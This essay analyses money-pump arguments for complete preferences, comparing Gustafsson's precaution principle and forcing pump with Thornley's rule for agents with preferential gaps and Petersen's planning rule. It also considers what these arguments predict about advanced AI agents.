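If one of the two choices is irrational, one could use forward induction to argue that it is the second. An agent using forward induction deliberates on the assumption that its own earlier choices were rational. On that assumption, giving up A made sense only as a way of getting B, so the agent should now take B. Gustafsson himself asks why the earlier choice should matter at this point. The agent can no longer get A, so having turned it down is a sunk cost. Game theorists use forward induction to predict what other players will do next. An agent could also use it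 to predict its own later choices, but at the last node it has none left to predict.

This reply relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson assumes at this stage. Only A- and B are still available at the last node, and the agent does not prefer B, so choosing A- there is not irrational. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley regards Decision-Tree Separability as crucial to money-pump arguments and probably false. His alternative, on which an agent takes account of the options it has turned down, would block the argument here.

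Given separability, only the first choice can be irrational. Gustafsson adds that this is also the choice the agent would regret, because it passed over A, which it prefers to A-, whereas at the last node it passed over B, which it does not prefer to A-.

On the argument so far, moving on is irrational only if the agent then takes A-. An agent that moves on and takes the orchestra job seems to have done nothing wrong. In 2016, Gustafsson suggested that choosing A- makes the earlier choice irrational, whereas it would have been rational had the agent chosen B. He now rejects that view because it lets a later event determine whether an earlier choice was rational. According to the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, whether a choice is rational, along with the beliefs and preferences behind it, does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may still depend on what the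 agent expects to choose, so the principle is compatible with backward induction.

### The precaution principle

Together, these principles imply a requirement that Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies when an agent knows its decision problem and can either take X, which ends the problem, or go on to choose between X- and Y. X- is a souring of X, and the agent strictly prefers X to X- and does not prefer Y to X-. The agent must then take X. In the example of the two jobs, the agent must keep A whenever moving on leads to a choice between A- and something it doesn't prefer to A-.

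The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the agent moves on from A and that none of its beliefs, preferences or choices is irrational.
2. Consider what would have been the case if it had taken A- at the last node. Its beliefs and preferences up to then would have been the same. By Future-Choice Independence, they would not have been irrational either.
3. The sequence of moving on and then taking A- would have violated a requirement of rationality.
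4. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices would have been irrational.
5. By Decision-Tree Separability, taking A- would not have been irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer B to A-. So moving on would have been irrational.
6. By Future-Choice Independence, moving on is irrational whatever the agent does next, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Step 3 needs slightly more than Unexploitability, which covers only what the agent could have kept. Gustafsson assumes that the sequence would be just as irrational if the agent had started with something else and could have obtained A by accepting an offer. He calls this the Irrationality of Single Sourings. This stronger assumption seems harmless, because in either case the agent gets A- when A was available. The forcing pump will also rely on it.

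He also offers a more general rule, precautionary backward induction, though he considers his argument for it slightly less conclusive. The rule compares the results that each option might lead to if the agent makes no irrational choices later. It forbids choosing X over Y if X might lead to something less preferred than a possible result of Y, while Y could not lead to anything less preferred than a possible result of X. Gustafsson concludes that moving on in the single-souring tree has a potential downside and no potential upside, because it might lead to A-, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything that the agent prefers to A.

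Either rule protects the agent in the single-souring tree, but neither helps in a tree that the economist Peter Hammond described in 1988, which has no safe option to keep. One branch leads to a choice between A- and B, and the other to a choice between A and B-, the orchestra job with $1,000 less. On the first branch the agent might take A- when it could have had A by the other route, and on the second it might take B- when it could have had B. But it might instead take B on the first branch or A on the second, so this tree doesn't force a loss either.

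### The forcing pump

Gustafsson's main tree has four nodes. A-- is the law job with $2,000 less. The agent starts with A, knows the whole tree, and has a preferential gap between every version of the law job and every version of the orchestra job.

- At node 1 it can exchange A for A-, which ends the matter, or move on to node 2.
- At node 2 it can exchange A for A--, which ends the matter, or move on to node 3.
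- At node 3 it can exchange A for B, which ends the matter, or move on to node 4.
- At node 4 it can exchange A for B- or keep A.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps its original job at its original salary. Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last node to argue that a rational agent with these preferences would accept the first offer and lose $1,000.

At node 4, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B-, so taking either would not be irrational. This step requires Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, the agent could reason that it turned down B one step earlier and so shouldn't now accept a worse version of the same job.

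At node 3, the agent can have B for certain or go on to a choice between B- and A. B- is a souring of B, and the agent doesn't prefer A to B-, so precaution requires it to take B. The argument needs the stronger premise about single sourings here, because B is a job on offer rather than the one the agent already holds.

At node 2, the agent can predict by backward induction that it would take B at node 3, so it is effectively choosing between A-- and B. Because it has a preferential gap between these options, separability again implies that neither accepting nor refusing would be irrational.

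At node 1, the agent can take A- or go on, which effectively means choosing between A-- and B. A-- is a souring of A-, and the agent doesn't prefer B to A--. By precaution, it must take A-. It ends up with the law job minus $1,000, although it could have kept the full salary by saying no four times.

Rationality now requires every step on the path to the loss, so an exploiter is sure to get $1,000 from a rational agent. To conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs one more premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. On this principle, preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational agent into such a loss in some possible situation, even if that situation never arises. The argument also requires that the four-node tree be possible.

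The pump also requires the gap to persist when either prospect is made slightly worse. Gustafsson's stipulation about gaps guarantees this for only one of the two prospects. He therefore adds a substantive principle, Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, according to which a gap that persists when one prospect is made slightly worse also persists under some slight worsening of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how to compare the prospects, and that there is no reason for this perplexity to persist after small losses to one prospect but not the other.

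The tree shows why Gustafsson needs this symmetry. Suppose cuts to the lawyer's pay left the choice open, but any cut to the musician's pay, however small, made the agent prefer A. The agent would then keep A at node 4 and could choose either B or A at node 3. At node 2 it could refuse A-- and be sure of getting B or its original job, so it would have no reason to pay at node 1. Symmetry is easy to accept for two careers with salaries, but harder to apply to a prospect in which one never exists, because that prospect has no slightly worse version. He deals with such cases by restricting the principle to prospects whose outcomes could be part of some decision the agent might face.

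If the agent's gaps are robust enough under small changes in money, one can increase the loss by placing a choice before a long run of such pumps with gradually smaller payments. The agent would then pay a large sum at that first choice to avoid the whole run.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The reasoning at node 1 relies on predictions about choices at nodes that a rational agent would never reach. It is unclear why an agent should expect to choose rationally at node 4 if it could get there only by choosing irrationally at node 3. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump against cyclic preferences avoids this problem, but the pump against preferential gaps does not, because at node 2 the agent may rationally continue the series instead of ending it.

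Gustafsson therefore gives a second argument, with the weaker assumption that the agent remains rational, and trusts itself to remain so, at every node it can reach without an irrational choice. The argument has three stages, which together rule out reaching the later nodes.

Suppose first that the agent could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. It would then expect to choose rationally at node 4, where it might take A or B-. Refusing B at node 3 would therefore be irrational, by precaution. But the agent has to refuse B to reach node 4, so it cannot reach all three nodes without an irrational choice.

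Suppose next that the agent could reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice. By the first stage, refusing B at node 3 would be irrational, so the agent would expect to take B there. At node 2 it might then take A-- or go on to node 3 and take B. Precaution therefore makes it irrational to refuse A- at node 1, so the agent can't reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice after all.

Finally, suppose the agent could reach node 2. By the second stage of the argument, it would be irrational to go on to node 3, so the agent would expect to accept A-- at node 2. But it prefers A- to A--, so it would be irrational to refuse A- at node 1. So the agent must accept the first offer.

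This deals with the worry about mistakes, but it doesn't make the conclusion less dependent on precaution, which the first two stages both use.

### Rabinowicz's counterexample

In 2012 Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to Rational Decomposition that uses the single-souring tree itself. He treats an agent with incomplete preferences as undecided between several complete rankings. Here, one ranking puts B (the orchestra job) first, then A, then A-, and the other puts A first, then A-, then B. Giving up A for B is not irrational, because the first ranking favours it, and neither is giving up B for A-, because the second ranking favours that. But together the two exchanges turn A into A-, which both rankings place below A, so the sequence is irrational although neither exchange is.

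Gustafsson answers that the example, as it stands, assumes a myopic agent, which treats each exchange as if it were the last. An agent that looked ahead would not evaluate the first exchange as a simple swap of A for B, because it would see that A- might follow. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in correspondence, in which the agent is highly confident when it gives up A that it will keep B, but turns out to be wrong. The first step then looks reasonable even for an agent with foresight. Gustafsson replies to this version with his general argument for Rational Decomposition, which is that the irrationality of the sequence would not guide the agent away from it at any moment.

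That reply is effective against someone who insists that the sequence is irrational and that each choice is fine. It is less effective against someone who concludes from the example that the sequence wasn't irrational either. The agent gave up A because it had good grounds to expect B, and it later made a choice it hadn't expected to make. This is unfortunate and costs the agent $1,000, but it is not obviously irrational. This objector can accept Rational Decomposition and reject the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which requires the agent to know the decision tree but makes no exception for an agent that is reasonably mistaken about its own later choice. Step 3 of the derivation would then fail for such agents.

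A defender could respond that such an agent shouldn't have been confident. If taking A- at the last node isn't irrational, rationality alone gives the agent no reason to expect that it will take B. But people often predict their own choices on other grounds. A diner can be sure that she will order her usual dish without thinking it irrational to order another.

### Paying to avoid a choice

The most natural objection to the forcing pump is that the agent doesn't need to pay. It can refuse every offer and keep A, or it can take the orchestra job at node 3. Neither course violates its preferences or leaves it with something worse than another available outcome. Precaution requires the agent to avoid a later choice because it might choose badly, even though the agent will make that choice itself and can choose well.

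Gustafsson discusses a version of this objection in which the agent is certain of what it will do. Teddy Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz had both considered agents that follow a fixed tie-breaking rule whenever they prefer neither option. Suppose the agent knows that its rule favours B, the orchestra job, over A-. It seems reasonable for the agent to move on from A and take B, but precaution forbids this.

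He replies that the derivation of precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so its premises should be just as plausible for an agent that is certain of taking B. He also suspects that the objection seems strong because people confuse it with a similar one, that an agent with such a rule would be irrational to break it at the last node. That claim would block the derivation, but it contradicts Decision-Tree Separability, and he leaves it for his discussion of resolute choice.

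The first point can equally be used against him. If the premises imply that an agent acts irrationally when it gives up A in the certain and correct belief that it will get B, that counts against the premises. The second point is incomplete, because the objector doesn't have to say that breaking the rule would be irrational, only that the agent won't break it.

The two utility functions used earlier for these jobs make the disagreement more precise. A, A- and B score 10, 9 and 5 on pay, and 2, 1 and 8 on music. Suppose the agent treats its own later choice as a chance event and thinks that, if it moves on from A in the single-souring tree, it will take B with probability q and A- otherwise. Moving on then has these expected utilities:

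- on the pay function, 5q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 4q, which is always below the 10 for keeping A;
- on the music function, 8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q, which is above the 2 for keeping A whenever q is greater than 1/7.

So if the agent thinks it has at most a one in seven chance of taking the orchestra job, keeping A scores at least as well as moving on by both functions and better by at least one. The agent then strictly prefers to keep A, as precaution requires. If the chance is higher, each option scores better by one function, so the agent has a gap between them, but precaution still requires keeping A. The remark that moving on has no upside leaves out that B is much better than A by one of the two functions, even though the agent doesn't prefer B to A overall. An agent that always follows precaution gives up every chance of B that comes with a small risk of this kind.

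If we extend the scale by one step, A-- scores 8 on pay and 0 on music. At node 1 of the forcing pump, an agent that expects to end up with B with probability q and with A-- otherwise strictly prefers to pay for A- only when q is at most 1/8. Above that, it has a gap between paying and not paying, and it pays only because of the precaution principle. An agent that was certain it would refuse all the offers would prefer not to pay, since A scores higher than A- on both functions. Gustafsson would deny that a rational agent could be certain of this, because precaution would require it to take B at node 3. But someone who doubts the precaution principle won't be persuaded by a prediction that relies on it.

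The forcing pump therefore forces a loss only on agents that follow precaution, whether or not they are right to follow it. An agent that ignores the principle can go through all four nodes and keep its job. Like the agent in the single-souring tree, it may lose but doesn't have to. Gustafsson's case is thus a dilemma in which an agent either ignores precaution and can end up with a loss by picking freely at its gaps, or follows precaution and pays to avoid that risk. To escape, the agent needs some reason not to take A- after giving up A. The obvious reason is that it gave up A, but Gustafsson rules this out by assuming separability.

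### A comparison with ambiguity aversion

A later money pump shows how much the argument depends on precaution. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) uses a similar tree, in which the agent pays at the start to avoid a later choice, but this agent has complete preferences. It is averse to ambiguity, meaning that it prefers bets with known chances. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. Whether the bet is on red or on black, the agent would rather bet on the known urn than on the unknown one.

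Suppose the agent will first learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on red from the unknown urn does, so the agent will be indifferent between them. If they don't match, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it will then rank one of the two bets on the unknown urn at least as high as the other. Suppose it ranks red at least as high as black. Then, whichever it learns, it will rank red from the unknown urn at least as high as red from the known urn, although it now strictly prefers red from the known urn. If it ranks black higher, the same reasoning applies to the bets on black.

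Elga and Gustafsson turn this reversal into a forced loss. The agent starts with the bet on the known urn, reduced by a small penalty. It can either accept a slightly larger penalty and stop, or learn whether the balls match and then choose between its current bet and the bet on the unknown urn. Because of the penalty, it would choose the unknown urn whatever it learned. It can predict this, and at the start it prefers the known urn to the unknown one, even with the larger penalty. So it accepts the larger penalty, although it could have kept its current bet with the smaller one.

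The agent in this tree has a strict preference at every node where it has to choose, and it can confidently predict its later choice. It pays because it prefers paying to what it knows would otherwise happen, whereas the agent with preferential gaps pays to prevent something that its preferences merely fail to rule out. The later argument doesn't help against gaps, because it uses completeness at the step where the balls don't match. For agents with incomplete preferences, Elga and Gustafsson refer readers to the 2022 book and to Gustafsson's article *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* in *Theory and Decision*.

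They also acknowledge that vulnerability to a money pump doesn't by itself show irrationality. A pump counts against one kind of preferences only if other preferences are safe from pumps, so the argument also needs a converse result that suitable preferences are safe. In the 2022 book, Gustafsson argues that agents who conform to expected utility theory and use foresight avoid exploitation, even when the series of offers is infinite. If he is right, expected utility maximizers have an advantage over an agent that obeys precaution, but they don't have this advantage over an agent with gaps that avoids losses in another way.

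### What completeness would demand

Another worry is that completeness is too demanding for any finite mind, since there are far more pairs of options than anyone could consider. Gustafsson replies that a preference between two options is a disposition to rank them mentally in a certain way if one were to compare them. He gives the example of a calculator, which can work out any sum with a compact procedure, without storing the sum of every pair of numbers. A rational agent would need a similar procedure for ranking options. This partly answers Kulveit's point that real agents lack the resources to compare everything with everything.

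The calculator example shows that complete preferences need not take up unlimited storage, but it gives no reason to prefer a procedure that always yields a ranking. An agent could use an equally compact procedure that scores two options on pay and on music and ranks them only when the scores agree. This procedure would not rank the law and orchestra jobs, however long the agent thought about them.

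The definition also limits the 2022 argument to agents with "psychologically real" rankings. Bales, by contrast, understands an AI's preferences as dispositions to choose, which an observer could establish without knowing how the system represents its options. An agent may have no mental ranking of A- and B, and so have a preferential gap on the psychological definition, yet always take B when offered the two after giving up A. Gustafsson's principles require this agent to keep A, even though it never makes the losing choice of A- that made keeping A seem necessary.

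## Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

An agent that always takes the orchestra job after giving up the law job will never suffer the loss in the single-souring tree, even if choosing otherwise would not be irrational. *There are no coherence theorems* generalizes this into a rule: once an agent has turned down some option X, it never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to X. Thornley claims that the rule makes agents with preferential gaps immune to every money pump for completeness. His other claim, which is easier to defend, is that given some assumptions the rule never requires these agents to change or act against their preferences.

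If the agent moves on to node 2 of the single-souring tree, it has turned down the law job A. The rule therefore excludes A-, the same job with $1,000 less, and the agent takes the orchestra job B, which doesn't go against any preference. The rule allows the agent to end up with either A or B, whereas Gustafsson's precaution principle would make it keep A.

In the forcing pump, someone offers the agent A-, then A--, then B, then B-, each in exchange for A, and the agent keeps A if it refuses all four. Suppose it refuses the first offer.

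- At node 2 it must refuse A--, because it has turned down A- and strictly prefers A- to A--.
- At node 3 it may take B or refuse it, since it doesn't strictly disprefer B to anything it has turned down.
- At node 4, if it has refused B, it can't take B-, so it keeps A.

An agent that follows this rule ends up with one of the two jobs at full pay. Gustafsson's argument for paying at node 1 relied on two mistakes the agent might make later: taking B- after refusing B, and taking A-- after refusing A-. An agent that knows it follows the rule knows it won't make either mistake, so it no longer has that reason to pay.

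However, the rule doesn't require the agent to refuse the first offer, because at node 1 the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. It could accept A- there and lose $1,000 without breaking the rule, even though it would have kept A by refusing all four offers.

### Why the rule never conflicts with a preference

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will receive, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X at node 1 and has to choose between Y and Z at node 2.

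1. At node 1 the agent knew that moving on would lead to a choice between Y and Z. If it had strictly dispreferred both of them to X, it would have taken X. It moved on, so there is at least one of them that it doesn't strictly disprefer to X.
2. Suppose, for contradiction, that the rule requires it to act against a preference at node 2. Then the rule excludes one option, say Y, because the agent strictly prefers X to Y. This leaves only Z, although the agent strictly prefers Y to Z.
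3. The agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By transitivity, it strictly prefers X to Z.
4. So it strictly disprefers both Y and Z to X, which contradicts line 1.

Only line 1 depends on knowledge of the offers and on backward induction. Even without them, transitivity ensures that whenever the rule excludes an option, it also excludes everything the agent ranks strictly below it, so the rule can never leave the agent with only an inferior choice. But if line 1 is false, the rule can exclude every option.

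Thornley says that the proof extends easily to trees with more endings, which is true if the agent takes the rule into account when it looks ahead. Suppose it can take A+ at node 1, or B+ (the orchestra job with $1,000 more) at node 2, or else choose between A and B at node 3, and that it refuses A+. At node 2 its preferences also allow it to refuse B+, because it might then get A, and it has a gap between A and B+. But at node 3 the rule would then exclude both A, because the agent turned down A+, and B, because it turned down B+. The agent can avoid this by taking B+ at node 2, which doesn't go against any preference. More generally, it can always move towards an ending that isn't worse, by its own preferences, than anything it has turned down or is about to turn down.

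### When later offers are a surprise

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley gives an example in which the agent is wrong about what comes next. At node 1 it can take A or move on to what it thinks will be a choice between A+ and A-. It moves on, intending to take A+. At node 2 it finds that the options are A- and A--. The rule excludes both, since the agent strictly prefers A to both. It has to choose one, so it takes A- and ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had taken A.

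Thornley attributes this loss to the agent's mistaken belief, not to its preferences. All the options are versions of the law job, so there are no preferential gaps among them. An expected-utility maximizer with the same mistaken belief would have lost the same amount.

A commenter replied with a tree in which gaps do make a difference. The agent first chooses between A- and B-. If it takes A-, it then gets an unexpected choice between A and B-. If it takes B-, it gets an unexpected choice between B and A-. An agent that is indifferent between A and B, and prefers each to its lower-paid version, ends up with A on the first branch and B on the second. An agent with gaps might take B- on the first branch, although it could have had B on the second. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the only option the agent has knowingly turned down is B- itself. Complete preferences do prevent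 it, though they don't protect against every surprise.

How much this matters depends on how often agents know their offers in advance. Gustafsson's argument about rationality can assume that they do, but the assumption is harder to justify when predicting the behavior of AI systems, which will meet offers they didn't foresee. Elsewhere in the comments, Thornley says he has become less convinced that the assumption is reasonable for such predictions.

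Chance events cause a related problem. Suppose the agent turns down A for another law job that will probably pay $10,000 more but might pay $5,000 less. It ends up with the lower salary, and someone then offers it A- instead. It should accept, but the rule forbids this because it has turned down A and strictly prefers A to A-. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned X down.

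Taken literally, this restriction weakens the rule too much. An exploiter could toss a coin between the two offers in the single-souring tree, and the agent would then be free to take A-. Under the commenter's own proposal, which works better, the agent first uses its preferences to eliminate options and applies the rule only if several options it cannot compare remain. The unlucky lawyer then accepts A-, strictly preferring it to their current job. After the irrelevant coin toss, the agent cannot compare B and A-, so the rule applies and it takes B.

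### Passing up an improvement

Thornley's rule replaces an older one, which he takes from John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019). Under the older rule, an agent gives up what it has only for something it strictly prefers. Wentworth describes an agent that won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushroom, and each can veto a change. Economists have used a similar condition, called inertia. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) attributes to Bewley the assumption that an agent with incomplete preferences leaves its default option only for an alternative it prefers.

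The older rule works well in the trees discussed so far. In the single-souring tree, the agent never gives up A. In the forcing pump, it refuses all four offers, including the first, which Thornley's rule would let it accept.

It fails in the single-sweetening tree. The agent starts with A.

- At node 1 it can keep A, which ends the matter, or exchange A for B and move on to node 2.
- At node 2 it can keep B or exchange it for A+, the law job with $1,000 more.

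An agent that follows the older rule doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it keeps A, even though making both exchanges would have given it A+, which it strictly prefers to A. Looking ahead doesn't help, because the agent has a preferential gap between B and A+ and can predict that it would refuse to exchange B for A+. Giving up A would therefore leave it with B, which it doesn't prefer to A. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, though nobody has taken anything from it. *Why Subagents?* argues that the committee doesn't throw away resources, which is true of the resources it already has but not of those it could have gained.

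Thornley's rule allows the agent to reach A+ but doesn't require it to. If the agent moves on, it may take either B or A+, since it doesn't strictly prefer A to either. Keeping A at node 1 also follows the rule, because the agent hasn't yet turned down A+. Backward induction doesn't give a definite prediction either, because the agent has a preferential gap between B and A+.

The two utility functions used earlier show when the agent's preferences alone would be enough. A, A+ and B score 10, 11 and 5 on pay, and 2, 3 and 8 on music. Suppose the agent thinks that if it moves on, it will take A+ with probability q and B otherwise. Moving on then has these expected utilities:

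- on the pay function, 11q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 6q, which is at least the 10 for keeping A when q is at least 5/6;
- on the music function, 3q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 5q, which is always above the 2 for keeping A.

If q is at least 5/6, the agent strictly prefers to move on. If q is lower, it has a preferential gap between moving on and keeping A. For example, an agent that would toss a coin between A+ and B may keep A without violating its preferences or Thornley's rule.

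Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction, which compares the possible results of each option, could fill this gap. Moving on leads to B or A+. The agent prefers A+ to A and doesn't prefer A to B, so the principle requires it to move on rather than keep A. For the same reason, the principle requires an agent that follows Thornley's rule to refuse A- at node 1 of the forcing pump, since refusing can only lead to A or B, whereas it requires an agent without that rule to accept A-.

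This combination works only if "possible" results are those the agent might actually bring about, given that it follows the rule. Gustafsson instead counts as possible every result the agent could reach without choosing irrationally. He thinks taking A-- at node 2 of the forcing pump would not be irrational, so he counts A-- as possible even if the agent is sure never to take it.

The rule also needs a broad definition of "turned down". In Hammond's tree, an agent choosing between A- and B has refused a branch on which it could have had A, but it has never refused an offer of A itself. The rule excludes A- here, and so gives the immunity that Thornley claims, only if the agent treats every option that its earlier choices put out of reach as turned down.

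Even then, the rule depends only on earlier choices, so it doesn't stop the agent from keeping A in the single-sweetening tree. To rule that out, the agent has to compare A with the options it can still reach. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) does this with Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule for choosing among whole plans. Petersen wants agents to be "opportunistic", meaning they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

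### Sunk costs and resolute choice

Gustafsson's objection to forward induction applies to any rule of this kind. The job the agent turned down is a sunk cost, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid A-.

Someone who makes the usual sunk-cost mistake, such as sitting through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket, does something she would now prefer not to do. Thornley's proof shows that, under its assumptions, an agent following his rule never does this. The job it turned down affects its choice only when its preferences don't settle the choice. Gustafsson's objection is therefore that the agent would do nothing irrational if it ignored the rule and took A-, not that the rule makes it choose badly.

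The rule resembles resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. He thought of a resolute agent as reaching a cooperative arrangement between its present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) observes that resolute choice makes an agent's choices depend on parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. It also questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible.

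Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and thinks none of them answers the money-pump arguments. Most have little in common with Thornley's rule. In one version, the agent sticks to its plan even when it would now prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson considers this irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences to match the plan. He replies that if agents must give up their original preferences to avoid exploitation, this supports the argument against those preferences. A third version assumes that an agent can't depart from a plan it has adopted. He thinks this misdescribes planning, since we can abandon our plans. He also thinks that binding oneself would be an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain.

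In other versions, the agent cares about keeping to its plans, either because it has a second-order preference for steadfastness or because it treats "A- when I could have had A" as a different outcome from A-. Gustafsson argues that a second-order preference adds nothing, because the description of an outcome should already include everything the agent cares about. He also thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one has been money pumped. The chance to have had A is also a sunk cost once A is gone.

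The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although the option of giving it to Benjamin is the same as before. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. He thinks this differs from caring about a lost opportunity as such.

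Thornley's rule doesn't depend on any of these ideas. The agent keeps its preferences, describes its outcomes as before and can still take A-. The rule is closest to the milder policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach and attributes to Rabinowicz. But Thornley's rule doesn't require the agent to have settled on a plan, only to remember what it turned down. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required the Conservative Approach, his money pump for completeness would fail.

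Gustafsson argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down, using the last node of the forcing pump. Suppose the agent planned to refuse every offer and keep A, and it now has to choose between A and B-. When it made the plan, it didn't prefer A to B-. It presumably rejected the plan of taking B- only because it could have had B instead. B is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies, and Gustafsson concludes that it wouldn't be irrational to take B-. He grants that taking it would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but thinks that this doesn't affect the choice the agent has now.

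This argument shows at most that the agent may abandon its plan. It doesn't show that keeping A would be irrational, and Gustafsson doesn't claim this. An agent could therefore keep A every time it reached this node without violating any requirement he defends there.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* pointed out that agents with cyclic preferences could defend themselves in a similar way, by refusing any exchange that would complete a money pump or by refusing to trade at all. But an agent with cycles, like the professor, would sometimes have to act against a present preference to avoid a money pump, while an agent with gaps never has to. Remembering past choices may therefore make gaps acceptable without making cycles acceptable.

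### What rationality requires and what agents will do

Gustafsson's version of Decision-Tree Separability is about which choices are rational. Thornley points out that the argument about AI needs a different version, because its conclusion is a prediction about how agents will behave. It needs the claim that what a sufficiently advanced artificial agent is disposed to choose at a node will not depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. That claim is false if even one such agent follows Thornley's rule.

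The AI version thus assumes that advanced agents will choose as if they had no memory of what they turned down. This is a strange assumption to make about agents that are also supposed to know the whole decision tree in advance. Gustafsson allows the agent to remember, but denies that the memory gives it a reason to choose one way rather than the other. He may be right about reasons, but it doesn't follow that we know what the agent will do when its reasons don't determine its choice.

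Gustafsson and Thornley could both be right about node 2 of the single-souring tree. Gustafsson only has to show that no requirement of rationality forbids taking A- there, even if no agent would take it. Thornley's claim that an advanced agent could consistently avoid A- without losing much is compatible with that, since he doesn't have to show that taking A- would be irrational. But Gustafsson also needs his precaution principle to apply to an agent that is sure it will never take A-, which is much harder to accept.

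Even if Gustafsson's whole argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. To conclude that, we would also have to assume that they will meet every requirement of rationality, including those they could violate without losing anything. People usually expect AI systems to become more rational because irrational ones lose resources, and their designers or the systems themselves will correct this. An agent that follows Thornley's rule and also takes available improvements has no such losses to correct, at least when it knows its offers in advance.

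Thornley's argument also has limits. A single advanced agent that follows the rule would refute the claim that no such agent will, but not the weaker claim that most won't. Refuting the weaker claim would require evidence about how AI systems choose. *There are no coherence theorems* instead argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences might adopt the rule because it prevents losses and never goes against a preference. But an agent could also prevent these losses by completing its preferences. Having the rule as an alternative weakens the money-pump argument for expecting completeness, but we still don't know which of the two an AI system would choose.

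### Memory and other agents

Another commenter on the post objected that following the rule takes memory, and that an agent might get better results by using that memory for something else.

The agent doesn't have to remember every option it has turned down. It can forget one if it strictly prefers another that it has also turned down. For example, if it has refused both A+ and A, it can forget A, because by transitivity anything it considers worse than A it also considers worse than A+. For the two careers, it needs to remember at most the best law job and the best orchestra job it has refused. The list could still become long for an agent with gaps among very many kinds of goods. As the list grows, it also settles more of the agent's later choices, and some critics argue that the agent's preferences will eventually become complete in effect.

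The rule also makes planning harder. If Decision-Tree Separability holds, an agent can work out the best choice in a later situation once and reuse the answer wherever that situation comes up. Dynamic programming, a standard method for solving long decision problems, relies on this. Under Thornley's rule, an agent choosing between A- and B may take either if it hasn't turned anything down, but must take B if it has refused A, so it has to treat these as separate cases. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* draws a similar conclusion about resolute choice, for which dynamic programming is at best an auxiliary tool. Backward induction still works, but the agent may have to consider many more cases.

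The same commenter expected Thornley's proof to hold for agents that are alone or surrounded by others who respect property rights, but not for agents with predators. A sheep can't avoid being eaten by turning down an offer. The rule does assume that the agent is free to refuse, as it is in every tree above. But complete preferences wouldn't protect the sheep either. As Bales noted, satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory doesn't protect an agent against threats. The objection would favour completeness only if some kind of coercion worked on agents with incomplete preferences but not on expected-utility maximizers, and the commenter doesn't describe one.

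## A planning rule for agents with preferential gaps

Thornley's rule still lets an agent accept A- at the start of the forcing pump and keep A in the single-sweetening tree. Petersen's rule prevents both losses by requiring the agent to compare whole plans before acting. Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* in reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with preferential gaps play strictly dominated strategies. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems such gaps so that the systems would let people shut them down, and the proposal would be much less attractive if the gaps made the systems incompetent.

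Petersen uses two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, so its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences at each step would allow it to. Petersen notes in a footnote to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the second standard implies the first. An agent that considers each node of the single-souring tree separately can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

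### Choosing when some options can't be compared

To compare plans, an agent needs a way of choosing from a set when it can't rank all the members. Petersen takes one from Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, who argues that transitivity can demand comparisons an agent has no grounds to make. In his example, a teacher knows her students' marks only as ranges:

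- Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English.
- Bob has 56–65 in maths and 66–75 in English.
- Carol has 75–85 in maths and 55–65 in English.

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is ahead of Bob in maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each ahead in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann at least as high as Carol, but Bradley doesn't think she is rationally compelled to.

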